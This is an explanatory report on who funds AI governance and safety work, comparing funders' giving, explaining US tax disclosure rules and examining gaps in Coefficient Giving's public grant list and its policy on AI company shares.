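# Philanthropic foundations as funders of AI governance: who pays, and how much the public can see

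## Who funds AI governance and what funders must disclose

Philanthropic foundations and wealthy donors pay for much of the independent work on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects society and how governments should regulate it. Their money supports think tanks, university centres, campaign groups, research laboratories outside the AI companies, and training for people who want to enter the field. An AI governance grant funds research, policy, advocacy, oversight or training on how AI is built, used or regulated. This includes grants to laboratories that study how to keep very capable systems under human control and to campaigns against racially biased face recognition.

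Grants that help a charity use AI tools do not count as funding for AI governance. For example, *Supporting Communities* (2026), from the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company OpenAI, lists 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million to explore what AI can do for community services, the arts and local journalism. The distinction is not entirely clear, because the money is unrestricted and the foundation also hopes the recipients will help shape how people use the technology. Excluding such grants can still change funding totals substantially. The foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in December 2025, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists $0 for the foundation that year, because Manifund, an open platform for grants, counts only AI safety, meaning work to stop advanced AI from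 doing serious harm.

The usual case for private money is its independence. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) that industry shapes the academic study of AI as well as its development, so funders need to support the organisations that try to hold companies to account. Amber Miller, president of the Hewlett Foundation, a large US foundation, made a similar case, writing that government and industry cannot close the gap in AI governance alone (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). Other donors stress urgency. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, argues that AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years and that organisations need months to hire and plan, so a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. Anamitra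 Deb of the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, however, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that philanthropy is tiny compared with the technology companies and their regulators.

### Two funding traditions

Some funders worry about catastrophe from people losing control of advanced AI or someone using it to build weapons. In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk. Open Philanthropy, started by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, later supplied most of the Center for AI Safety's funding, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. Now called Coefficient Giving, it approved its largest AI safety grant in 2026, $160 million, sixteen times the size of Musk's gift. The grant is for Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people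 intend.

The other tradition starts from rights, discrimination, labour and democracy. Its early grantees included the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, whose research on racial and gender bias in face recognition helped persuade Amazon and IBM to pull back from the technology in 2020. Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute opened in 2021 with $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League received at least $1.9 million from a similar group. A larger sum, $26 million, went to a joint MIT and Harvard initiative on the ethics and governance of AI between 2017 and 2022. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported all these figures, and it discloses that it receives funding from Ford, MacArthur, Open Society and Hewlett.

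The traditions also differ over who should choose the work. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own staff's research. Humanity AI, a coalition of US foundations, opened a $10 million call in September 2026 for projects in which workers, students, teachers or artists set the agenda. Its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) defines "community-led" to mean that the people a technology affects most define the goals and drive the work. An expert on runaway AI systems would have trouble qualifying under that definition. Most catastrophic-risk funders would probably have little interest in a proposal from a teachers' union.

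In 2023 the Chronicle divided donors by the source of their wealth, reporting that technology billionaires tended to back AI's benefits while foundations without technology money tended to study its dangers. There were already exceptions, since Musk and Moskovitz are technology billionaires who funded warnings about AI, and the division is less accurate now. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief whom the Chronicle placed among the enthusiasts, now funds AI safety research through Schmidt Sciences. Although the traditions are real, a foundation can fund both. Hewlett's first $10 million of grants on emerging technology went to AI Now, a critic of the industry, as well as to RAND and the Hoover Institution, which treat AI largely as a national security issue.

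### What the main funders give

The table compares the funders of the two traditions. Manifund compiled the first thirteen rows, last updated on 1 November 2026, and describes the numbers as rough and often best guesses. A dash marks a year with no figure for AI.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker with money mainly from Tuna and Moskovitz | $409M | $1B | 2025: two published grant lists added together. 2026: the funder's forecast |
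| OpenAI Foundation | Charity with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 for AI safety | $250M | 2026: estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $200M | 2025: a staff member's post. 2026: a target on a page since removed |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | 2026: published ceiling for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | UK and Swedish funder that pools donors' money | – | $100M | A job advertisement |
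| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process for Jaan Tallinn and, from 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | Joint grant rounds for several donors, announced July 2026 | $0 | $45M | Published forecast for the first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fund with several donors | $15M | $40M | 2025: estimate. 2026: private communication |
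| Schmidt Sciences | Science funder of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | 2025: published. 2026: estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | $0 | $11M | Projection from published running totals |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin fund of the investor Jan Beckers | – | $10M | Estimate from a pledge of €50M over three to seven years |
| Manifund | Open grants platform | $6M | $8M | Platform data, projected to a full year |
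| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M | 2025: public database. 2026: money the old fund had left |
| Future of Life Institute | Nonprofit concerned with extinction risk | $7M | – | Published list of eight grants |
| Hewlett Foundation | Private foundation | – | $20M | Published: $10M granted, $10M planned. Includes biotechnology and quantum computing |
| Humanity AI | Coalition of ten philanthropies | – | $10M | One open call only |
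| Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller, Open Society | Long-established foundations | – | – | Press reports of single grants, no annual AI total |

Manifund's thirteen rows add up to about $566 million for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving supplied 72%. For 2026 they add up to about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient's share is 54%. If these forecasts hold, the field will still depend on one funder, though less than in 2025.

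Some of those dollars appear twice because of regranting, where a funder gives money to an intermediary that then makes its own grants. Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot, which now has its own row in the table. Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient, also provides $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round and has joined Lightcone Commons. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* announced a joint funding call of about $10 million with Macroscopic, which both funders may count. Even if all of these amounts were counted twice, correcting for it would lower the 2026 sum by less than $100 million, which supports Manifund's view that double counting does not change the broad picture. Gifts from Longview's clients to other funds in the table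 are harder to estimate.

Differences in scope distort comparisons more. Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling on all its giving, including animal welfare. By one account, Longview directed $60 million to AI safety in 2025, while its figure of over $75 million covers every cause. Coefficient Giving reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and training, a narrower field than that covered by the two funds Manifund added up. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a headline figure of more than $1 billion for all causes. Comparing that figure with the $1 billion expected for 2026 would suggest no growth, although AI giving more than doubled.

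The bottom rows of the table contain little data for a different reason. Lists of AI safety funders leave out the second tradition, whose foundations often make embedded grants, meaning AI governance grants filed under a non-AI heading such as democracy or justice. The Hewlett Foundation's funding is easier to identify because it announced a five-year, $100 million initiative on technology and security in July 2026 (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). For Ford or MacArthur, an outsider would have to check the grants one at a time. The gap between the top and bottom rows therefore does not measure how much richer one tradition is.

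### Promised, approved, paid

The figures also mix commitments, approvals and disbursements. A commitment is money a funder has publicly promised, an approval is a formal decision to make a particular grant, and a disbursement is money the funder has paid out. These stages can be years apart, and press releases tend to lead with the largest figure.

The amounts a foundation commits, approves and pays out can differ widely, as OpenAI's charity shows. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion with no time frame, and in March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion within a year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). By late September it had announced seven commitments worth $815 million, approved agreements for more than $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million, according to figures from the trade publication Inside Philanthropy relayed by Manifund. Those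 payments were less than one hundredth of the $25 billion commitment. The $1 billion goal counts approved agreements, so the foundation can meet it before paying out most of the money. That seems to be roughly what happened. In early December, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on The New York Times, put approvals over eight months at $1 billion and payments at several hundred million. All of these sums cover the foundation's entire work, including disease research.

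Funders can also announce money that never arrives. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found that the fund seems never to have given the money and that the announcement is no longer on its website.

### What the public can read

Whether anyone can check such numbers depends mostly on the legal form through which the money travels.

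**Private foundations** disclose the most. A private foundation is a US charity with one or a few donors, and each year it files Form 990-PF with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Federal regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires an itemised list of all grants paid or approved for future payment, with the amount, the recipient's name and address, and a concise purpose. The only exception is for very small sums to people in need. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* (2026) reject a purpose that reads only "grant" or "contribution", but they accept one as short as "for fellowships". A fellowship in AI policy can therefore be listed without any mention of AI. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* explains that private foundations, unlike most exempt organisations, must also disclose the names of their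 contributors.

Line 3a of the form lists grants paid during the year, and line 3b lists grants approved that year but not yet paid by the end of it. Suppose a foundation approves a $3 million grant in 2025 and pays it in three equal annual installments, starting that year. The 2025 return shows $1 million on line 3a and $2 million on line 3b. The next two returns each show $1 million on line 3a and nothing on line 3b, because the IRS tells foundations to leave out unpaid grants from earlier years. Over the three years, line 3a alone adds up to the correct $3 million, but adding both lines gives $5 million.

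The public gets this information late. The return is due on the fifteenth day of the fifth month after the financial year ends, which is mid-May for most foundations, and they get an automatic extension if they request one. The Musk Foundation's return for 2025 reached the press in November 2026, so a grant made in January 2025 could have stayed hidden for 22 months. A large foundation that files late without good cause pays at most $65,000 per return, which is trivial for an institution with billions, but it loses its tax exemption if it doesn't file for three years. Once a return is filed, anyone may ask the foundation for a copy, and the Council on Foundations' *Public Disclosure of Form 990-PF* says the foundation must supply it for three years.

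**Public charities** draw support from a wider public or meet other legal tests, and they file a different return, Form 990. The word "foundation" in a name does not determine legal status. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, is a public charity, and Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why. Form 990 itemises grants only for recipients above a reporting threshold, according to OpenGrants' *Finding and Qualifying Funding*, a guide for grant seekers. The Council on Foundations' *Public Disclosure Requirements for Foundations* says organisations other than private foundations may redact donor information, but the rest of the return is public.

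OpenAI reported grants of $7,610,333 in its Form 990 for 2024. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), its return for 2025 showed about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations, and The New York Times had obtained that return by 1 December 2026, eleven months after the year closed. At that pace, the return covering the foundation's much larger 2026 grants will become available near the end of 2027.

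**Donor-advised funds** prevent the public from tracing grants to individual donors. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor pays in, takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later, while the charity legally controls the money. The charity's return lists grants from all its accounts together and does not name the donor behind any of them. In 2025 the Musk Foundation put $20 million into such an account at Fidelity Charitable, according to JawaPos.com's *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026), which cites Fortune's reporting. The foundation's return records that transfer, but no public document will link later grants from the $20 million to Musk.

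Limited liability companies (LLCs) do not have to publish a list of their grants. A private foundation cannot hide grants simply by setting up an LLC that tax law treats as part of the foundation, because the IRS requires the foundation to include that LLC in its own return. An LLC owned by a person or a business does not appear in any such return. The newest example is a fund announced by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of Anthropic's shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a wholly owned LLC "rather than a 501(c)(3)", the tax-code section for charities. Anthropic says it wants the freedom to switch between forms of giving, and it ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political gifts. It also promised details of the fund's governance and a public-benefit report, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit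 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Both disclosures would be voluntary. A public charity that receives money from an LLC may redact the donor's name, so the public may be unable to trace the grant through either organization.

**Advocacy groups** under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can lobby far more freely than charities. They file Form 990 and must report the amounts they grant to others, but they need not reveal their donors to the public. A private foundation that transfers money to such a group must report the transfer in a separate part of its own return, so the public can identify the foundation as a donor there. Donors who are individuals or LLCs can't be identified this way.

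**Fiscal sponsors** are charities that receive grants for projects with no legal status of their own. They cause a milder kind of confusion because tax records show the sponsor's name. Funds inside a larger host can be hard to identify for much the same reason. The Ford Foundation launched its Disability x Tech Fund, which fights algorithmic bias against people with disabilities, through the intermediary Borealis Philanthropy. Tax returns may name only Borealis unless the purpose line mentions the fund. A filing cycle later, the sponsor's own return can show where the money went next, but it will not match each payment to the original funder.

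Disclosure is patchier outside the United States. Charities in England and Wales normally file annual accounts within ten months of their financial year's end with the Charity Commission, which publishes them. The accounts have to name only the larger grants to institutions. The European Union has no common rule, and each member state sets its own. Outsiders often depend on what funders volunteer, which can be little. Astralis, which has a UK and a Swedish entity, publishes no totals on its site, so the $100 million figure for it comes from a job advertisement. Manifund found that the GTR fund in Berlin publishes no annual budget, grant totals or grant counts.

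### Voluntary lists and their limits

Many funders publish more than the law requires, listing their grants in a database on their website long before any tax return appears. Kavate (2024) compared these databases for Inside Philanthropy in *Legacy Foundations Love Listing Out Their Grants. Billionaire Givers?*. Almost all the old foundations had one. Billionaires' operations ranged from publishing full lists to publishing nothing, and Kavate sorted these operations into six groups, using mainly climate funders as examples. The classification is based on a reporter's four years on the beat and not on a count, but its distinctions are useful.

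Kavate placed the Gates Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, among the most open donors. Next came donors with excellent databases who give through LLCs and donor-advised funds, such as MacKenzie Scott and the Ballmer Group. Nobody can check their databases against a tax filing for missing grants. Scott can therefore omit any grant she chooses, while a private foundation must still report in its tax return any grant it leaves off its website.

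A funder can disclose its grants without publicising them. Sergey Brin's family foundation gave more than $500 million in 2022 and had no website, yet its Form 990-PF lists every grant. Bloomberg Philanthropies issued many press releases but no grant list. Its foundation's return accounted for $977 million of the $1.7 billion that the whole operation gave in 2022, so its itemised share, the part of a funder's estimated giving that an outsider can match to individual grants, was about 57%. Larry Page's foundation had sent 99% of its grants to donor-advised funds in recent years. Kavate's last group consists of donors whose names are unknown.

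The law has not changed in two years. The IRS instructions for 2025 returns still require the full list from private foundations, Musk's foundation still pays into a donor-advised fund, and Anthropic has chosen an LLC. Voluntary disclosure has increased at some funders and decreased at others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes each recommended grant, including 115 in its 2026 main round, and Manifund runs its grants in public. But Coefficient Giving, which inherited the open practices Kavate praised at Good Ventures, has left its record $160 million AI grant off its public list.

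Voluntary disclosure is also easy to reverse. Kavate noticed that Arnold Ventures had taken offline a database listing grants from all its branches, which a spokesperson attributed to infrequent use. In AI funding, Lightcone Commons launched in July 2026 with a tentative list of donors and the sum each would give. Manifund recorded that by November Lightcone Commons had removed the amounts for all but two donors from its site, which also no longer mentioned two anonymous donors from the original list.

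### Three questions for any funder

Three separate questions describe a funder's openness better than a single scale from open to secret. A single scale would put Scott's operation near the open end and Brin's foundation near the secret end, even though only Brin's grants can be checked.

A programme is *declared* if the funder publicly names a budget line or fund as being about AI. Hewlett's initiative mostly meets this test, although it shares its budget with biotechnology and quantum computing. A Ford grant to an algorithm watchdog under a justice heading would not, whatever its size. When a programme is declared, outsiders know where to look and have a total to compare the grants against.

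A proper grant list gives each recipient and amount, and preferably the date and purpose. Partial lists are common, so it is worth working out what share of a funder's giving is itemised. For example, one outside database estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million since it started, and can match about $4 million of that (9%) to individual grants.

To verify a funder's published grants, an outsider needs a second record whose contents the funder can't change at will. Form 990-PF is the best such record because the law dictates what goes in it. The Hewlett Foundation says its return includes a complete list of the year's grants, so a reader can compare that list with the foundation's website. Where no such return exists, a grantee's announcement or a co-funder's list may confirm a single grant, but neither can show that a funder's list is complete.

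A foundation can announce its spending well before the public can see who receives the money. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants under its "AI resilience" programme, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. Its next tax return should name the recipients above the disclosure threshold, but only long after they have begun to spend the money.

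## Coefficient Giving: a named AI programme with an incomplete public list

Coefficient Giving has a fund with AI in its name and publishes a list of that fund's grants, which is more than many large donors do. However, the grants listed for 2026 add up to far less than the sums Coefficient has announced. Delays in publishing grants probably explain much of the gap, but outsiders can only put bounds on the rest.

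### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

The organisation began as a partnership between GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for charities doing the most good per dollar, and Good Ventures, which Tuna and Moskovitz started in 2011. According to Coefficient's account in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the partners wanted to apply GiveWell's focus on cost-effectiveness to riskier causes with less evidence. They called the project GiveWell Labs and later Open Philanthropy. Tuna spun it out of GiveWell in 2017. In November 2025 it took its present name, which reflects that it now works with several donors, as Forbes India reported.

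Its AI grants began in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Few people worked on the risks of advanced AI then, so the early money went mainly to training and to young research centres. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some Stanford students were running on the side. That programme became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), whose first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, used this example in the annual letter to show that the benefits of early grants grow over time. He picked it as a success, so it is weak evidence about the average grant.

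Open Philanthropy became the field's largest funder mostly because it started early and had a huge fortune behind it. Berger, who came from the global health side of the organisation, at first doubted that the AI work was as important or as tractable as colleagues thought. According to the letter, he expected every year that AI progress would slow down. It didn't, and Berger, who is now in charge of the whole budget, treats fast progress as the default.

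### The donors and the entities that pay

Coefficient directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, so roughly four fifths came from Tuna and Moskovitz. Their share of the AI money is probably higher, because Forbes India links money from the two outside donors it names to funds focused on lead poisoning and economic growth. Those donors are Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe and Lucy Southworth, who is married to the Google co-founder Larry Page.

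The couple has enough money to keep giving for a long time. Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025 and Good Ventures' assets at about $10 billion, with more in donor-advised funds. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. At that rate, the combined $21 billion would last about ten years even if the investments earned nothing.

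Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy. Coefficient's staff investigate and recommend grants, and one of several legal entities then awards the money. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* names these entities. The last column of the table is based on the general disclosure rules for each legal form.

| Entity | What it does | What the public can learn from tax filings |
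|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | Private foundation that awards grants | Every grant, with recipient and amount |
| Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc | Public charity that awards grants | Grants above a threshold, but not necessarily the donors |
| Coefficient Giving Action Fund | 501(c)(4) group that awards grants | Grants to others, but not necessarily the donors |
| Donor-advised funds | Accounts at public charities that award grants | The host charity's grants, with no link to the donor |
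| Coefficient Giving LLC | Employs the staff who investigate and recommend grants | Makes no grants |
| Coefficient Giving Research | Employs most of the researchers | Makes no grants |

Because of this structure, a grant missing from Good Ventures' tax return may have gone through the public charity or a donor-advised fund, whether or not it appears in Coefficient's database. The database is the only public list that covers all these channels, and Coefficient decides what goes into it.

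Coefficient formally advises donors, who decide what to fund, but its main donors also sit on its boards. Tuna chairs the boards of both the LLC and the research nonprofit, and Moskovitz and Berger are members of both. Elie Hassenfeld, a co-founder of GiveWell, sits on the LLC's board. Outside donors get advice from an organisation that Tuna and Moskovitz oversee, though they don't have to follow it.

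### What the AI fund pays for

The Navigating Transformative AI fund is a declared programme because its name states its subject. My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, a listing for researchers seeking funding, divides the fund's work into three areas. Technical safety research aims to make advanced systems trustworthy, robust and controllable. Governance and policy work develops rules and institutions for managing AI development. Capacity building, which Coefficient also calls fieldbuilding, trains people and supports the organisations that bring them into the field.

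Coefficient's published totals allow only a partial split between these areas. According to Berger's letter, its technical safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Coefficient also reports combined totals for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. If those totals include all of the technical safety giving, then security and fieldbuilding received $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025, and technical safety's share grew from 27% to 45%. Berger attributes the increase in technical safety giving to better AI models, which made it easier to test safety ideas by experiment. He writes that money and people then became the main shortage, and that the technical team responded by publishing a detailed call for proposals.

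Coefficient does not mention governance in its combined figures. It does fund governance work, and recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, but readers cannot work out from these totals how much it spends on influencing or informing governments. That amount is the most important missing number for a public that wants to know who pays for AI policy.

Some AI grants are also listed outside the AI fund's subject heading. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended £845,790 (about $1.04 million) for the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work on alignment. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reproduces the grant summary, which lists the grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". This is an embedded grant at a funder with a declared AI programme, and someone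 who searched only for AI headings could miss it.

### Bigger grants, fewer approvals

Coefficient expected its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole previous year. The increase surprised its leadership. Berger had written in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because some teams would spend their time starting new organisations that could absorb money later. By September, Coefficient reported that most of the catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million it had ever made had come since January.

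Staff time is the main limit on this growth, so Coefficient has cut steps from its grantmaking. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Investigations are shorter too, especially for grants that staff think are clearly good enough. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

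The $160 million grant to Resolution took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of that sum, $108 million is firm, including a small budget for regranting to other alignment researchers. The other $52 million, almost a third of the grant, depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs, so Coefficient may never pay it.

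Resolution, formerly called Sequent, wants AI systems to do part of the theoretical work on alignment, and it plans to spend the money on researchers and computing. Coefficient is its only funder for now, so no other funder has had to judge whether the plan is worth $160 million. Resolution hopes to raise money from others once it has results.

Established grantees have also grown. Redwood Research, a laboratory known for work on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, received $36 million in November 2025, Smith reported. Less than a year later, Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. That is more than double what Coefficient had given Epoch in the previous four years. In several cases, the grantmakers asked grantees for bigger plans than they had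 first proposed.

If a grantmaker spends three months on a decision that was obvious after three weeks, a good project waits and so do the applicants behind it. Faster approval avoids that delay, but it gives fewer people the chance to notice a mistake. Because one funder supplies more than half of the field's money, a hasty approval can also draw staff and attention to a weak idea, and few other donors are large enough to correct for that. The two-person rule applies to typical grants, and Coefficient may well have put the $160 million through more checks.

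### Adding up the database

On 15 October 2026, Manifund added up Coefficient's database lists for two funds: Navigating Transformative AI, and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities, which also pays for AI work.

| | 2025 | 2026, as listed on 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating Transformative AI fund | $324.3M (189 grants) | $240.6M (75 grants) |
| Catastrophic-risk opportunities fund | $85.0M (43 grants) | $46.3M (13 grants) |
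| Both lists | $409.3M (232 grants) | $286.9M (88 grants) |
| Coefficient's stated total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $351M | Over $1B expected for the year, $352M of it in August |

For 2025, the two lists together exceed the stated total by $58.3 million, but the figures are not directly comparable because the lists cover more kinds of work. The AI fund's list includes governance, which is not named in the stated total's description, and the opportunities fund can pay for catastrophic-risk work unrelated to AI. A proper comparison would exclude those grants, but they are not separated out in Manifund's sums.

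The arithmetic still shows what one would need to know. Let *G* be the governance grants in the AI fund, and *O* the technical, security and fieldbuilding grants in the opportunities fund. If the stated total leaves out governance, the amount missing from the two lists, in millions of dollars, is

351 − (324.3 − *G*) − *O* = 26.7 + *G* − *O*.

If governance received $60 million of the AI fund and $40 million of the opportunities fund belongs in the stated total, $46.7 million is missing from the public lists. If the figures are $20 million and $60 million instead, the result is negative and the lists are large enough to cover everything. At most $85 million of the opportunities fund can belong in the stated total, so some money must be missing from the lists if governance received more than $58.3 million of the AI fund. Below that amount, the published totals are compatible with a complete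 list.

The grant counts are also inconclusive. Berger's letter reports more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, while the database has 189 entries for the entire AI fund, including governance. Coefficient sometimes groups similar grants into one entry, which could account for the difference.

The result for 2026 is much firmer. Coefficient committed $352 million in August, but the two lists together show $286.9 million for the first nine and a half months of the year. Even if every listed grant dated from August and fell within the stated categories, at least $65 million would be missing from the lists. Mismatched categories could explain that gap only if Coefficient has entered some of these grants under a third fund.

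Manifund identified three of the absent grants by name:

- Resolution, $160 million
- Redwood Research, more than $70 million
- Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians, $10 million

These come to at least $240 million, equal to 84% of the two lists' total for the year. They bring the 2026 figure to about $527 million. To reach $1 billion, Coefficient would need another $473 million in grants that were either unlisted in mid-October or still to come. Manifund's update of 1 November still described all three as missing.

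An ordinary delay may explain the missing entries. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that entries typically appear "within a few months", and allows for waiting until a grantee makes its own announcement. Resolution announced its grant in July, so Coefficient was no longer waiting for that, but a delay of about three months is still consistent with the policy. The other two grants became public only in September. The 2026 list is certainly incomplete, but that is not yet evidence that Coefficient is hiding anything. Delay will be a poor explanation if Resolution is still missing from the list in spring 2027.

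The database's totals for past years can also change. In the two weeks before 1 October 2026, the opportunities fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants. Over the next two weeks, a new entry added $1.2 million to the fund's 2026 total. The same calculation can therefore give different results two weeks apart, so anyone checking these figures should save a dated copy of the list.

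### What Coefficient withholds, and why

Under Open Philanthropy's older publishing policy, the communications team drafted a page explaining what the grant was for and why the organisation had made it. The grant investigator checked the draft and could send it to the grantee for comments. Open Philanthropy said it published almost all its grants. It made exceptions because some grantees live in countries whose governments target people who run charitable projects, some work on contentious political issues where publicity could help their opponents prepare, and some ask for privacy. In 2023 it also removed the names of most individual recipients, including from some old pages, but kept the amounts and focus areas.

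The current policy is much shorter but gives the same reasons for leaving grants out. It says that each fund's database contains "the vast majority" of the fund's grants, and that Coefficient omits grants in rare cases where publication would endanger someone's safety or privacy or make the work much less effective. The new policy improves on the old one by giving a rough deadline.

The biggest loss to the public is the written summaries, which Coefficient published for most grants from 2012 until mid-2025. In a few sentences, the summary for the alignment accelerator recorded the sum in two currencies, the purpose, an earlier grant to the same programme, the budget heading and a later change to the amount. Coefficient's policy gives no reason for ending the summaries, but the likely one is to save time, since Open Philanthropy had admitted to a backlog. Outsiders lost this way to check Coefficient's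 reasoning while it was also requiring fewer people to approve each grant internally.

The case for withholding some grants is strongest when disclosure would endanger people. A researcher who organises AI safety meetings under an authoritarian government could be imprisoned because of a database entry, and that risk outweighs any reader's curiosity. Disclosure can also invite political attacks, even in the United States. In 2026, Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* named Coefficient's past grantees in criminal justice and the exact sums they had received, including $11.75 million for the Alliance for Safety and Justice. Coefficient had stopped those grants in 2021. Its critics said it had "quietly" funded these groups, so publishing detailed records earned it little credit for openness.

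Still, the political exception is hard to defend from the public's point of view. The opponents a grantee wants to surprise are often legislators, companies or other campaigners in an ordinary democratic dispute. They and voters have a fair interest in knowing who pays for the other side. That interest grows with the funder's share of the field, and Coefficient could leave its funding for a large part of a country's AI safety lobby undisclosed without breaking its own rules. Safety and privacy also don't explain why a grant would be missing from the public list for an organisation like Resolution, which announced its own grant.

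Coefficient Giving's *Operating Values* lists openness as one of the organisation's four values. It could act on that value by publishing, once a year, the total it has withheld from its public list. This would pose almost no risk to anyone, since it would expose no grantee, and it would let outsiders distinguish grants that are late to be listed from those kept secret. Neither policy includes such a figure.

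### The equity rule and the Anthropic shares

Coefficient also invests in companies, because some safety and biosecurity work happens in for-profit firms. This creates a conflict of interest, since Coefficient also funds AI policy work and a law that helps one of those companies would make Coefficient richer. To address this, Coefficient announced on 22 October 2026 that, by default, neither it nor Good Ventures will keep the shares they get by investing in AI and biosecurity companies. The shares will go to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets.

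Coefficient transfers the shares immediately rather than holding them while their value rises, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The charity expects no cash from the shares for some time. Manifund reports that Coefficient estimates the investments will total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, though grants will remain Coefficient's main tool.

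The rule removes most of the direct conflict for new investments, because no profit flows directly back to Coefficient. If Coefficient buys $20 million of shares in a start-up and they become worth $1 billion, the gain pays for bed nets. The words "by default" allow exceptions, and a funder may still want a company it has backed to do well for the sake of its own reputation.

There is an indirect route, because the recipient is already one of Coefficient's biggest grantees. In August 2026, Coefficient gave the Against Malaria Foundation $212 million of Good Ventures' money for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Coefficient Giving, 2026). If the charity later sold donated AI shares for $300 million, and Coefficient decided it therefore needed $100 million less in grants, Good Ventures would have an extra $100 million for other causes, including AI policy, thanks to an AI company's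 success.

That seems unlikely to happen soon. The Against Malaria Foundation says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years, so it has room for both the shares and the grants. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) also reports that $2 billion is set aside for GiveWell's malaria grantmaking over 2027 and 2028. Promising not to reduce grants in response to share sales would close the remaining gap.

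The rule's main weakness is that it covers only future investments. Forbes India reported that Tuna and Moskovitz gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017 and own no part of the company. Moskovitz did, however, invest in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and served as a nonvoting observer on its board. Early in 2025 the couple moved that stake into a nonprofit vehicle to direct any large return to philanthropy and, in Tuna's words, "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

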